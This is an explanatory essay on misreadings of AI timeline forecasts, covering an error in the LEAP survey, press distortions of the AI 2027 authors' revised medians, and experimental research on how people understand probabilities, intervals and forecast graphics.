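That person's overall median would fall between 2050 and 2065, at around 2057 if the curve is roughly straight between those years. Their p90, if they have one, would be after 2099. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore a misreading, since the person in the table gives only a 40% chance of AGI by then.

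Even the table is only an approximation for the whole panel, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts give 100%, 80% and 50% as the chance that the panel will ever agree, and 50%, 90% and 20% as the chance that it will agree by 2050 if it ever does. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall chances of 50%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 50%. To find the panel's true median, an analyst has to combine each person's answers first.

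Under the question's rules, the panel also decides when AGI has arrived. The date it settles on will be later than the technology's actual arrival if members want years of evidence before they agree, and earlier if an impressive product persuades them too soon. The institute needs some such rule to score the forecasts, and no neutral authority exists to declare that AGI is here.

Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and their median year was 2047. The two groups' medians are only three years apart, while the experts' 25% and 75% dates are 26 years apart. The median date for AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among members of the public. LEAP's experts have been too cautious before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think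 About the Future of AI Research*, their median forecast for a hard coding benchmark was a score of 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

The superforecasters' 2047 matches the date from the 2023 survey only by coincidence. The survey's date comes from averaging researchers' probabilities for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, if science continues undisturbed. The superforecasters' date is the median of their individual forecasts about non-physical work, and it applies only if the panel agrees before 2100.

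### When a share of votes became a probability

A LEAP survey described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%. LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, although the survey had not asked for that probability.

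A forecast share can differ a great deal from a probability. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 15% will choose it anyway. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

The report would then have stated that this expert saw a 30% chance of rapid progress, when the real figure was 20%.

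Two experts can also both answer 23% while holding very different beliefs. One might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to judge it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of rapid progress and expect the whole panel to recognise it if it happens.

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, spotted the mistake, and titotal worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A footnote in the report had described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario, which would also have given a different number. In titotal's example, an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

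The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. That describes the question accurately, but some respondents may have understood it differently. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some of the answers behind the 23% may therefore be probabilities rather than predicted shares of the panel, and nobody can now tell which.

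By then the original version had spread. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had presented the result as the odds experts gave to technology company leaders' rapid timeline.

The institute's researchers defended the question's design by saying that they wanted forecasts they could score in 2030. People may still disagree then about how fast progress has been, but a vote would give a definite result. They also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this question had little effect on them. titotal accepted that the error did not invalidate the report, but replied that only a handful of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, so readers were especially likely to quote this one. titotal proposed asking panellists directly for the probability of each scenario and,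 separately, how they expect the panel to vote. The institute could then score the second answer and publish the first as the experts' opinion.

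## What did the press get wrong about AI 2027 and its revisions?

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction of when AI would destroy humanity, typically from 2027 to 2034. Neither date was his forecast for the end of humanity, and 2034 came from a simulation that used another forecaster's inputs. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

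### What the forecasters believed in April 2025

In the *AI 2027* scenario, published on 3 April 2025, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027. Around the end of that year it becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI kills all humans by mid-2030 and one that is more hopeful.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. The AI Futures Project has since published the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI. In that history, "AGI" means roughly what the project now calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

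| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | None recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The older entries are rough. The 2070 figure, for example, is a guess at the median of someone who gave a 30% chance by 2040. The record also draws on some statements about slightly different milestones, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

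Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when he and his colleagues began drafting the scenario in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication.

### What the newspapers reported

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model on 30 December 2025. A week later, The Guardian published *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026), which began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to the article, he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

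The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also gave 2034 and called the forecast a "doom timeline". It described the change as "about a three-year delay", but three years after 2027 is 2030.

In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), the business magazine Inc. wrote that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, AI is not yet superintelligent in April 2027, and humanity survives for another three years even in the worse ending. The Daily Mirror's headline was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

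The story quickly spread to other outlets. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The technology site eWeek covered it in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), which introduced Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer".

### The errors

The AI Futures Project published a correction later in January. Its first objection was that The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc. had implied that the authors were confident about 2027.

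Inc. clearly did so. The Guardian's case is less clear, because it reported that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some authors had longer timelines. But many readers will take "most likely" to mean "more likely than not", even though Kokotajlo's most likely year in January 2026 had at most an 18% chance. The Independent's full article also used "most likely", but a short bulletin version left it out.

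The project also objected that The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had compared two different kinds of date. The old date, 2027, was the authors' most likely year, while the new dates came from a single run of the new model with every input set to its median. A date produced this way is neither the most likely year nor the median of all the runs. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians.

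The same four outlets also attributed the new dates to Kokotajlo, but the dates came from the forecast that the model's website opened with, which was based on Lifland's inputs. Inc. made the same mistake when it reported that Kokotajlo "forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034", though the project did not list Inc. for this error.

The 2034 date reported around the world was not Lifland's forecast for superintelligence either. Lifland's median for AGI, a less demanding milestone, was January 2035, so Lifland's median for superintelligence could not have been earlier.

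The coding dates have a similar problem. Kokotajlo's own median for Automated Coder was late 2029 at the time, not the early 2030s.

The press also presented a forecast of AI capabilities as a forecast of human extinction. This may be the most misleading change, but the project's list omits it. The new model estimates when AI will reach certain abilities, not what it will do with them. The Guardian's headline announced a delay to AI's destruction of humanity, even though its article acknowledged that the new forecast contained no guess for when that might happen.

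### Where the seven years came from

A fair comparison uses the same person, the same milestone and the same summary of the forecast on both dates. The AI Futures Project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later, from mid-2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved three and a half years later, from mid-2031 to January 2035. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI moved only about one year, from 2027 to 2028.

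The apparent delay from 2027 to 2034 is seven years, and it breaks down as follows.

| Part of the gap | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching from the most likely year to the median | 2027 | 2028 | 1.0 |
| Kokotajlo's actual change of view | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 |
| Switching to superintelligence and to a run with Lifland's inputs | December 2030 | 2034 | 3.5 |

Only about a third of the gap came from a change in Kokotajlo's forecast. The Independent's "three-year delay" was roughly correct, but it did not match the dates given beside it.

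Kokotajlo had already made most of the two-and-a-half-year change public before the new model came out. He gave a median of the end of 2029 in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November, which by the convention above accounts for about two years of the change.

The newspapers also quoted a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The Independent presented this as his explanation of the December revision, but he wrote it in November. In the same post, he pointed out that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published the scenario. Both newspapers printed that sentence, which contradicts the idea that the authors started from a forecast of 2027.

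### Why a published date moves

A forecaster's date can move because of new evidence, a change in the model, or the passage of time. Reporters tend to assume the cause is new evidence. The Guardian's subheading, for example, attributed the revision to progress that was "somewhat slower" than Kokotajlo had first predicted.

For the December model, the main reason was the second. The AI Futures Project compared the old and new models, using Lifland's inputs at their medians and assuming that growth in AI's time horizon would accelerate. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributed the five years to these changes:

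| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of the inputs, mainly for growth in time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments now limits progress, as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest change corrected faults in the old model. Its developers had unknowingly assumed that software research doesn't get harder as it advances. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder was developed.

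The model's date moved by five years, but about 88% of that shift came from its developers' assumptions and estimates. Only 0.6 years came from measured AI progress, because time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied. Even 0.6 years may be too high, since the calculation left out a strong result by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success rate.

A model with fewer mistakes should give better forecasts, so there is reason to take the revision seriously. But the revision is not evidence that AI progress had fallen five years behind schedule.

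Progress can also be slower than the scenario without being slower than its authors expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% when more data came in.

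A rough calculation shows what pace Kokotajlo had expected. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, about 2.25 years after publication. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was mid-2028, about 3.25 years after publication. If progress ran at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, that fraction would be

2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 69%

The measured pace was therefore close to what Kokotajlo's median implied. For Lifland, whose median was 6.25 years away, the same calculation gives 36%, so progress was well ahead of the pace that median implied. The comparison is crude, because both forecasters expected the pace to change over time. But it suggests that treating the 65% figure as a failed prediction means judging the authors against a timetable they had expected progress to fall behind.

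Lifland and Kokotajlo also calculated how the scenario's dates would change if progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace. The period from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, ending about a year and a half later rather than seven years later. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before accounting for AI's help with research.

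The passage of time alone probably had a small effect on Kokotajlo's median. Suppose that in April 2025 he saw a 4% chance of AGI by January 2026. When AGI did not arrive, his median would have moved to the date that had been his 52nd percentile. If his cumulative probability was rising by 10 to 20 percentage points a year near the median, that is a delay of about 1 to 2.5 months.

Over longer periods, the effect is easier to miss because other news can cancel it out, so a forecaster's median can stay the same even though their view has changed. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Time alone would have pushed it later, so his other reasons must on balance have pulled it earlier by about the same amount.

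### The dates move back

In April 2026, three months after newspapers reported a delay, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reason this time was new evidence. METR had improved its time horizon measure, and the newest AI models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half.

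Both forecasters also moved their TED-AI medians earlier by about a year and a half. This put Kokotajlo's at around mid-2029, reversing more than half of the two-and-a-half-year delay since April 2025.

In August, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved again, to November 2027. Lifland and colleagues called this only a slight change, although they had added two new methods to the model. They also estimated that events were now moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Over about eight months, Kokotajlo's median had shifted earlier by roughly two years, to within a year of the scenario's own date for automated coding.

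The January version of the story was still being repeated in October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), on the site Auton AI News, reported that Kokotajlo had revised his median AGI estimate "from 2027 to 2034". Voss wrongly presented the old most likely year (2027) and the model's date for superintelligence (2034) as medians for AGI. The article dated the supposed revision to January but did not mention the updates in April and August. A reader would have concluded that Kokotajlo was becoming more sceptical, when he had spent the year moving his dates earlier.

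### How much of the blame belongs to the forecasters?

The way the forecasters presented their results contributed to some of these mistakes. The AI Futures Project conceded that a fair comparison was tricky because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Its website also showed Lifland's inputs by default, although Kokotajlo was the project's leader and best-known member. A note at the top left explained this, but the project later made Kokotajlo's inputs the default to reduce confusion.

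The scenario also reads like a prediction. In its introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it "our best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like and wrote that "our goal is predictive accuracy". They also warned there that it was one of many possible futures. But they did not add the note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their medians were later, until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

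Careful readers could have found an explanation sooner in Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, which had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander admitted there that the team had kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change".

Some critics think the choice of 2027 was itself misleading. They argue that if Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, a scenario meant to show what the authors expected should have reached AGI in about 2029 or 2030. They also worry that if 2027 ends without superintelligence, many people may dismiss the authors as failed prophets and ignore the rest of the warning, even if the same events follow a few years later.

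The authors defend keeping the year partly on practical grounds. By the time Kokotajlo changed his median, the draft was nearly finished, and changing the year would have meant rewriting much of it. They also wanted the scenario to represent one person's view, because a compromise between several forecasters might not have been coherent. One of them argued that a scenario can fairly use the most likely year as long as it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about their choice.

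By that standard, 2027 was acceptable but close to the limit, since Alexander had put the scenario's dates at about the 20th percentile. The condition about openness is harder to judge, because the authors had published the explanation but most people would never see it.

An early arrival of AGI is also worth describing even if it is less likely than not, because a government that is unprepared in 2027 may have no chance to correct the mistake, while one that prepares too early can usually wait. This justifies publishing the scenario, but readers can't tell an early warning from a prediction unless it includes a probability.

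The scenario's title is harder to defend than the year it is set in. A scenario has to happen at some time, and its text can explain the choice. But many people will only ever see the title, and a subject and a year leave no room for an explanation. Calling the scenario "AI 2029" would have had the same problem.

Kokotajlo seems to have come to a similar view. In the team's survey to choose the name, his first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like". He later said that, of his top three, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than the title they used. Others involved with the project still think the short title was worth it because it attracted more attention.

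The forecasters therefore share the blame for the belief that they had predicted AGI in 2027. They are less to blame for the claim of a seven-year delay, since the website showed whose inputs it used. They are not to blame for Inc.'s claim of an apocalypse in April 2027, which contradicts the scenario's plot.

### "Will happen in 2027 after all"

In November 2026, ten months after correcting the newspapers, the forecasters published an update whose title had some of the same faults. The title ended "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They had shortened their forecasts mainly because of METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

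Below the headline, Lifland and colleagues were more cautious. They forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would "likely" arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

How well the headline matches these forecasts depends on what "intelligence explosion" means. If it begins when AI can do all AI research without human help, the relevant forecast is the one for SAR, and "looks like" is a fair, if informal, way to describe something the authors think more likely than not. If readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI will surpass top experts at almost everything in 2027, the headline goes too far, because the forecasts give a 35% to 65% chance that this does not happen by the end of that year.

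The headline also leaves out a condition. The forecast for SAR assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development, but the same post calls for the industry to pause or slow down to prevent what it says "will happen".

The words "after all" are also misleading, because they suggest that the group had predicted 2027, abandoned the prediction and then returned to it. The group had spent January trying to correct a similar story.

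Some reactions reduced the probabilities to a flat prediction. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accurately reported the 35–65% range for TED-AI but then summarised it as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027".

That summary presents a range centred on 50% as a prediction, and it replaces TED-AI with a term that the project uses only for a more advanced system. Tadepalli's title is also less of a disagreement than it appears, because a forecaster who gives TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 doesn't expect it in 2027 either.

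Tadepalli's main argument, however, depends on distinguishing the milestones. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research may support an earlier date for SAR, but it does not show that TED-AI will follow soon, because progress in other fields might need data that AI researchers can't easily collect. A headline about a single "intelligence explosion" leaves out this disagreement.

The trade press was more careful not to present dates as certain, but it was no more informative about how likely they were. Nine days after the update, the military news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline reported that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" is as consistent with a 5% chance as with a 65% chance.

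A similar headline, saying that TED-AI could arrive "as soon as next year", would have been defensible in January 2026, when newspapers were reporting a delay. Kokotajlo's p10 for TED-AI was then in 2027, so he saw at least a 10% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. By November, the group's range for the same deadline was 35–65%. The headline would have fit both forecasts, even though the chance had risen several-fold.

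Mowshowitz avoided these problems in one sentence when he put the probability of SAR in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Readers can tell which milestone and year he means and roughly how far he disagrees.

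## Which ways of showing a forecast do people understand?

People understand an uncertain forecast best when it gives numbers and states exactly what they refer to. Graphs can help people make decisions, but readers often think they show something else. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on weather, bus times, climate reports and official statistics. Some of it probably applies to AI milestones, although people see hundreds of weather forecasts turn out right or wrong, while each milestone is reached at most once.

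### A 30% chance of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the phrase in the title means. Participants could choose rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of the people in each European city did, where the most popular answer was rain for 30% of the time.

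Most participants understood the number but disagreed about what it was 30% of. People can misread medical risks in the same way. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac, meaning that three to five patients in ten would have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

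Several people in New York and Berlin thought that a 30% chance of rain meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. Readers could easily make the same mistake about AI forecasts, because news reports often mix individual forecasts with surveys of experts. Someone who hears "a 10% chance by June 2027" may think that one expert in ten expects the milestone by then.

Misunderstanding the rain forecast made little difference to what people planned to do. On average, those who chose the correct answer would take an umbrella when the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region". A similar mistake about an AI forecast could matter more. A reader who thinks "50% by 2030" means that AI will do half of all coding by 2030 would prepare for a gradual change that is certain to come, when the forecaster meant that a specific event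 has a 50% chance of happening by then.

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class, which is the set of cases a percentage refers to. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn explains a 20% chance of rain as rain on 20% of the days with exactly the same atmospheric conditions. A milestone happens only once, so it has no such set of cases. But a young woman in Athens gave Gigerenzer and colleagues an explanation that also works for single events: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." A writer could likewise explain Lifland's p10 for Automated Coder by asking readers to imagine 100 possible futures, in 10 of which the milestone arrives by June 2027.

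### When readers mistake a range for something else

Readers can use an 80% interval to judge how uncertain a forecast is only if they realise that it shows uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes an experiment in which many people misread the interval. Participants saw a forecast of the day's highest temperature and the night's lowest, with a bracket marking the 80% interval around the forecast value. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. They read the bracket as a definite forecast of how the temperature would change between day and night.

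Joslyn and Savelli call this a deterministic construal error, because people construe a statement about uncertainty as a statement of fact. They tried to prevent it with broken lines, blurred edges, a reversed bracket and a key inside the forecast, but people kept making the mistake at about the same rate. When the researchers gave the same information in words and numbers, without the graphic, 94% of participants identified the two temperatures correctly.

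Experts can make this kind of error too. Joslyn and Savelli report that a third of professional weather forecasters misread a map on which stronger colours meant a higher probability of rain. These forecasters thought the colours showed how much rain would fall.

The temperature bracket was easy to misread because weather websites often show daily highs and lows. Readers could just as easily mistake an AI forecast for the start and end of a process. Lifland's 80% interval for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and a reader might conclude that AI would start taking over coding in 2027 and finish in 2070. The sentence "There is an 80% chance that Automated Coder arrives between these dates" is harder to misread than a bar on a timeline.

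Readers who recognise an interval as uncertainty still have to guess what happens inside it. In the research that Joslyn and Savelli review, some people assumed that the middle was most likely, and others that every value was about equally likely. Both assumptions would badly distort Lifland's forecast. The middle of the interval is February 2049, 19 years after the actual median. If every month in the interval were equally likely, the chance of arrival by January 2030 would be

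10% + 80% × (31 months / 520 months) ≈ 15%

Lifland's figure was 50%.

*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, the original 2013 paper by Savelli and Joslyn, nevertheless found that intervals made people more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts. People who saw intervals also expected a narrower range of temperatures than people who saw a single number. People know from experience that temperature forecasts can be wrong, so they imagine a range even when nobody gives them one. This finding probably doesn't carry over to AI milestones, because few readers know whether such forecasts tend to be wrong by months or by decades.

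### The line inside the cone

When a graphic shows both a range and a best guess, people may look only at the best guess. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) examines a map that the US National Hurricane Center publishes when a storm approaches. A white cone shows where the centre of the storm may go, and a thin black line shows the forecast track. The storm's centre stays inside the cone only about two-thirds of the time.

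In August 2004, the black line on the forecast map for Hurricane Charley pointed at Tampa for more than a day. The storm then turned and hit Punta Gorda, about 70 miles south. The surrounding area had been inside the forecast cone for four days, but many residents had not left. In a later survey, about half of those who had stayed on that stretch of coast said they would have left if the storm had appeared to be heading directly for them.

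Broad and colleagues drew on interviews, 101 newspaper articles, surveys by government agencies and 962 public comments from people who chose to respond. They did not run an experiment, and they don't claim that the graphic caused people to stay. But their sources consistently indicate that people paid too much attention to the line. Removing the line may not be enough, because one person who saw a version with only dated dots reported having "mentally connected the dots".

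Joslyn and Savelli cite evidence that many people think the cone in a hurricane forecast shows the size of the storm, so they take a wider cone to mean a growing hurricane. Even some emergency managers have made this mistake.

Quoting the median of an AI forecast without the p10 and p90 is like showing the black line on the map without the cone. Printing "2030" in large type with the interval in small type underneath would probably not be much better. The finding about the map seems likely to carry over to AI milestones, because the most definite mark on a page attracts attention whether the event happens once or every year.

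### Words need numbers beside them

Writers often replace probabilities with words such as "unlikely". Readers find these words more natural but disagree widely about what probabilities they mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to solve this by assigning each term a fixed range. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%.

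In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in the sentences, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

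In every country, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC did, and still only 40% did when the numbers appeared too. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommends always giving a range of numbers with each term and redefining the terms to match ordinary usage.

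This result probably applies to AI forecasts too, because it concerns the meaning of ordinary words, and the IPCC's sentences are also about long-term changes that readers can't check the next day. If a writer calls a 10% chance of Automated Coder "very unlikely", readers may think the chance is well above 10%.

"Possible" is even less informative. Joslyn and Savelli review research in which people's interpretations of the word clustered around 5% and 55%. If a headline says that a milestone could "possibly" arrive next year, some readers may therefore think the chance is remote while others think it is more likely than not.

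### Counting dots

A graph can show a whole forecast, while words and intervals leave out most of it. A quantile dotplot divides the forecast into a fixed number of equally likely outcomes and draws one dot for each. In Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, 20 dots show when a bus might arrive, so each dot stands for a 5% chance. Someone willing to miss the bus two times in 20 can count two dots from the left and get to the stop by that time. Counting dots is easier than judging areas under a curve, and people read probabilities slightly more precisely from a few dots than from a smooth curve.

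Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether graphs of uncertainty lead to better decisions. Participants decided when to catch a bus and had an incentive to choose well. Some saw a single arrival time, some saw a graph of the possible arrival times, and others read a sentence stating a probability, such as an 85% chance that the bus would come in seven minutes or more.

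People who saw dotplots made the most consistent decisions. Their results varied by about 3 percentage points, 4 points less than in the control group. Cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus will arrive by a given time, worked nearly as well. Both worked better than the sentences, whose effect depended on which probability they gave.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the temperature experiment, in which plain text prevented a misunderstanding that every graphic caused, because the two experiments set people different tasks. The temperature experiment tested whether people could find the forecaster's best guess, which a sentence can state directly. The bus passengers had to weigh a long wait against a missed bus. A graph let them choose their own level of risk, while the sentence gave them only one probability.

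Dots should be as easy to count in a forecast of an AI milestone as in a forecast of a bus's arrival, but they are less certain to improve people's decisions. This is because a regular bus passenger can accept missing two buses in 20 and learn from experience whether that was a good policy, while someone preparing for an AI milestone gets only one outcome.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

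Forecasters may hesitate to publish a wide range for fear of seeming incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this fear, with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure. Others also saw a numerical range, or a statement that the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

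The vague sentence substantially lowered trust in the figure, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while the numerical range made no clear difference. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the figures by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figures.

The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some read that UK unemployment had risen to 3.9%, some read "an estimated 3.9%", and others saw 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Trust was about the same in all three groups. But the word "estimated" did not clearly make people think the figure was less certain, so writing "an estimated 2030" would probably not tell readers much about how uncertain an AI forecast is.

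These experiments concerned facts about the present, but *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) included a test of projections with 2,309 people in the UK. In May 2020, some participants read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Adding a range from 371 to 1,081 did not reduce trust in the figure or its source, but a vague statement about uncertainty again reduced trust in the figure.

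However, Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, across several studies, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

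Numbers probably have the same advantage over vague warnings when the subject is AI. How people would react to a range as wide as Lifland's is less clear. The top of the COVID-19 range was about three times the bottom, while Lifland's p90 was 53 times as far away as the p10 (530 months versus 10). When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, people found the figure about equally uncertain, but those changes were much smaller than the difference between the COVID-19 range and Lifland's.

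### One forecast in six formats

Lifland's August 2026 forecast for Automated Coder shows how much the choice of format matters. The misreadings in the table are inferred from the experiments on other subjects.

| Format | Lifland's forecast | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | January 2030 | It is due in 2030 |
| 80% interval | June 2027 to October 2070 | It starts in 2027 and finishes in 2070 |
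| Density curve | A tall hump before 2030, then a long, low tail | It will almost certainly arrive by 2030 |
| Cumulative curve | A line rising through 10%, 50% and 90% | AI will do half of all coding by 2030 |
| Chances by fixed years | 50% by the start of 2030, 50–90% by the end of 2040 | Half of experts expect it by 2030 |
| Counts | By June 2027 in 1 of 10 possible futures | One expert in ten expects it by June 2027 |

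A density curve shows the probability of each period as the area under the curve. Lifland put 40% on the 31 months before January 2030 and another 40% on the nearly 41 years after it. The two areas are equal, but the curve is on average about 16 times as high over the shorter period. Most readers will notice the hump and overlook the tail, particularly if the graph stops at 2050. The curve also can't show the probability that the milestone is never reached.

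A cumulative curve avoids this problem, because readers can look up the chance of arrival by any date. But it looks like a graph of progress. Lifland's curve climbs quickly until 2030 and then flattens, so a reader who ignores the label on the vertical axis could conclude that AI will improve rapidly and then stall. A title such as "Chance that Automated Coder has arrived" makes this mistake less likely.

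Stating the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year suits readers with a particular deadline in mind, such as an election or the end of a degree. But only the forecaster can supply most of these chances, and asking for them may produce later forecasts than asking for percentiles, as it did in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Counts make it easier to see how the probability is divided. With ten dots, Lifland's forecast looks like this:

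| Arrival of Automated Coder | Possible futures out of ten |
|---|---|
| By June 2027 | ● |
| June 2027 to January 2030 | ●●●● |
| January 2030 to October 2070 | ●●●● |
| After October 2070, or never | ● |

This version includes "never" and gives the late dates space in proportion to their probability. The label has to identify the dots as possible futures, since readers might otherwise think they represent experts or companies. Placing each dot at an exact date on a timeline would require more detail than Lifland published and could encourage readers to treat each dot as a separate prediction. Joslyn and Savelli describe a similar problem with maps of many possible hurricane tracks, where people expect more damage if one of the lines happens to cross their town.

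### Advice on wording AI forecasts

In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski suggested summarizing the 2023 survey's forecast with two years and their probabilities: experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but "it probably will (80%) by 2103". Giving two points instead of only the median year shows that the forecast is a distribution. A longer version also describes how much the experts disagree.

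The sentence puts a number next to each word, as Budescu recommends. For readers who need something even simpler, Adamczewski proposes saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This version is weaker because it leaves out the 40% chance that the true date falls outside the range, and readers may take the two years as limits.

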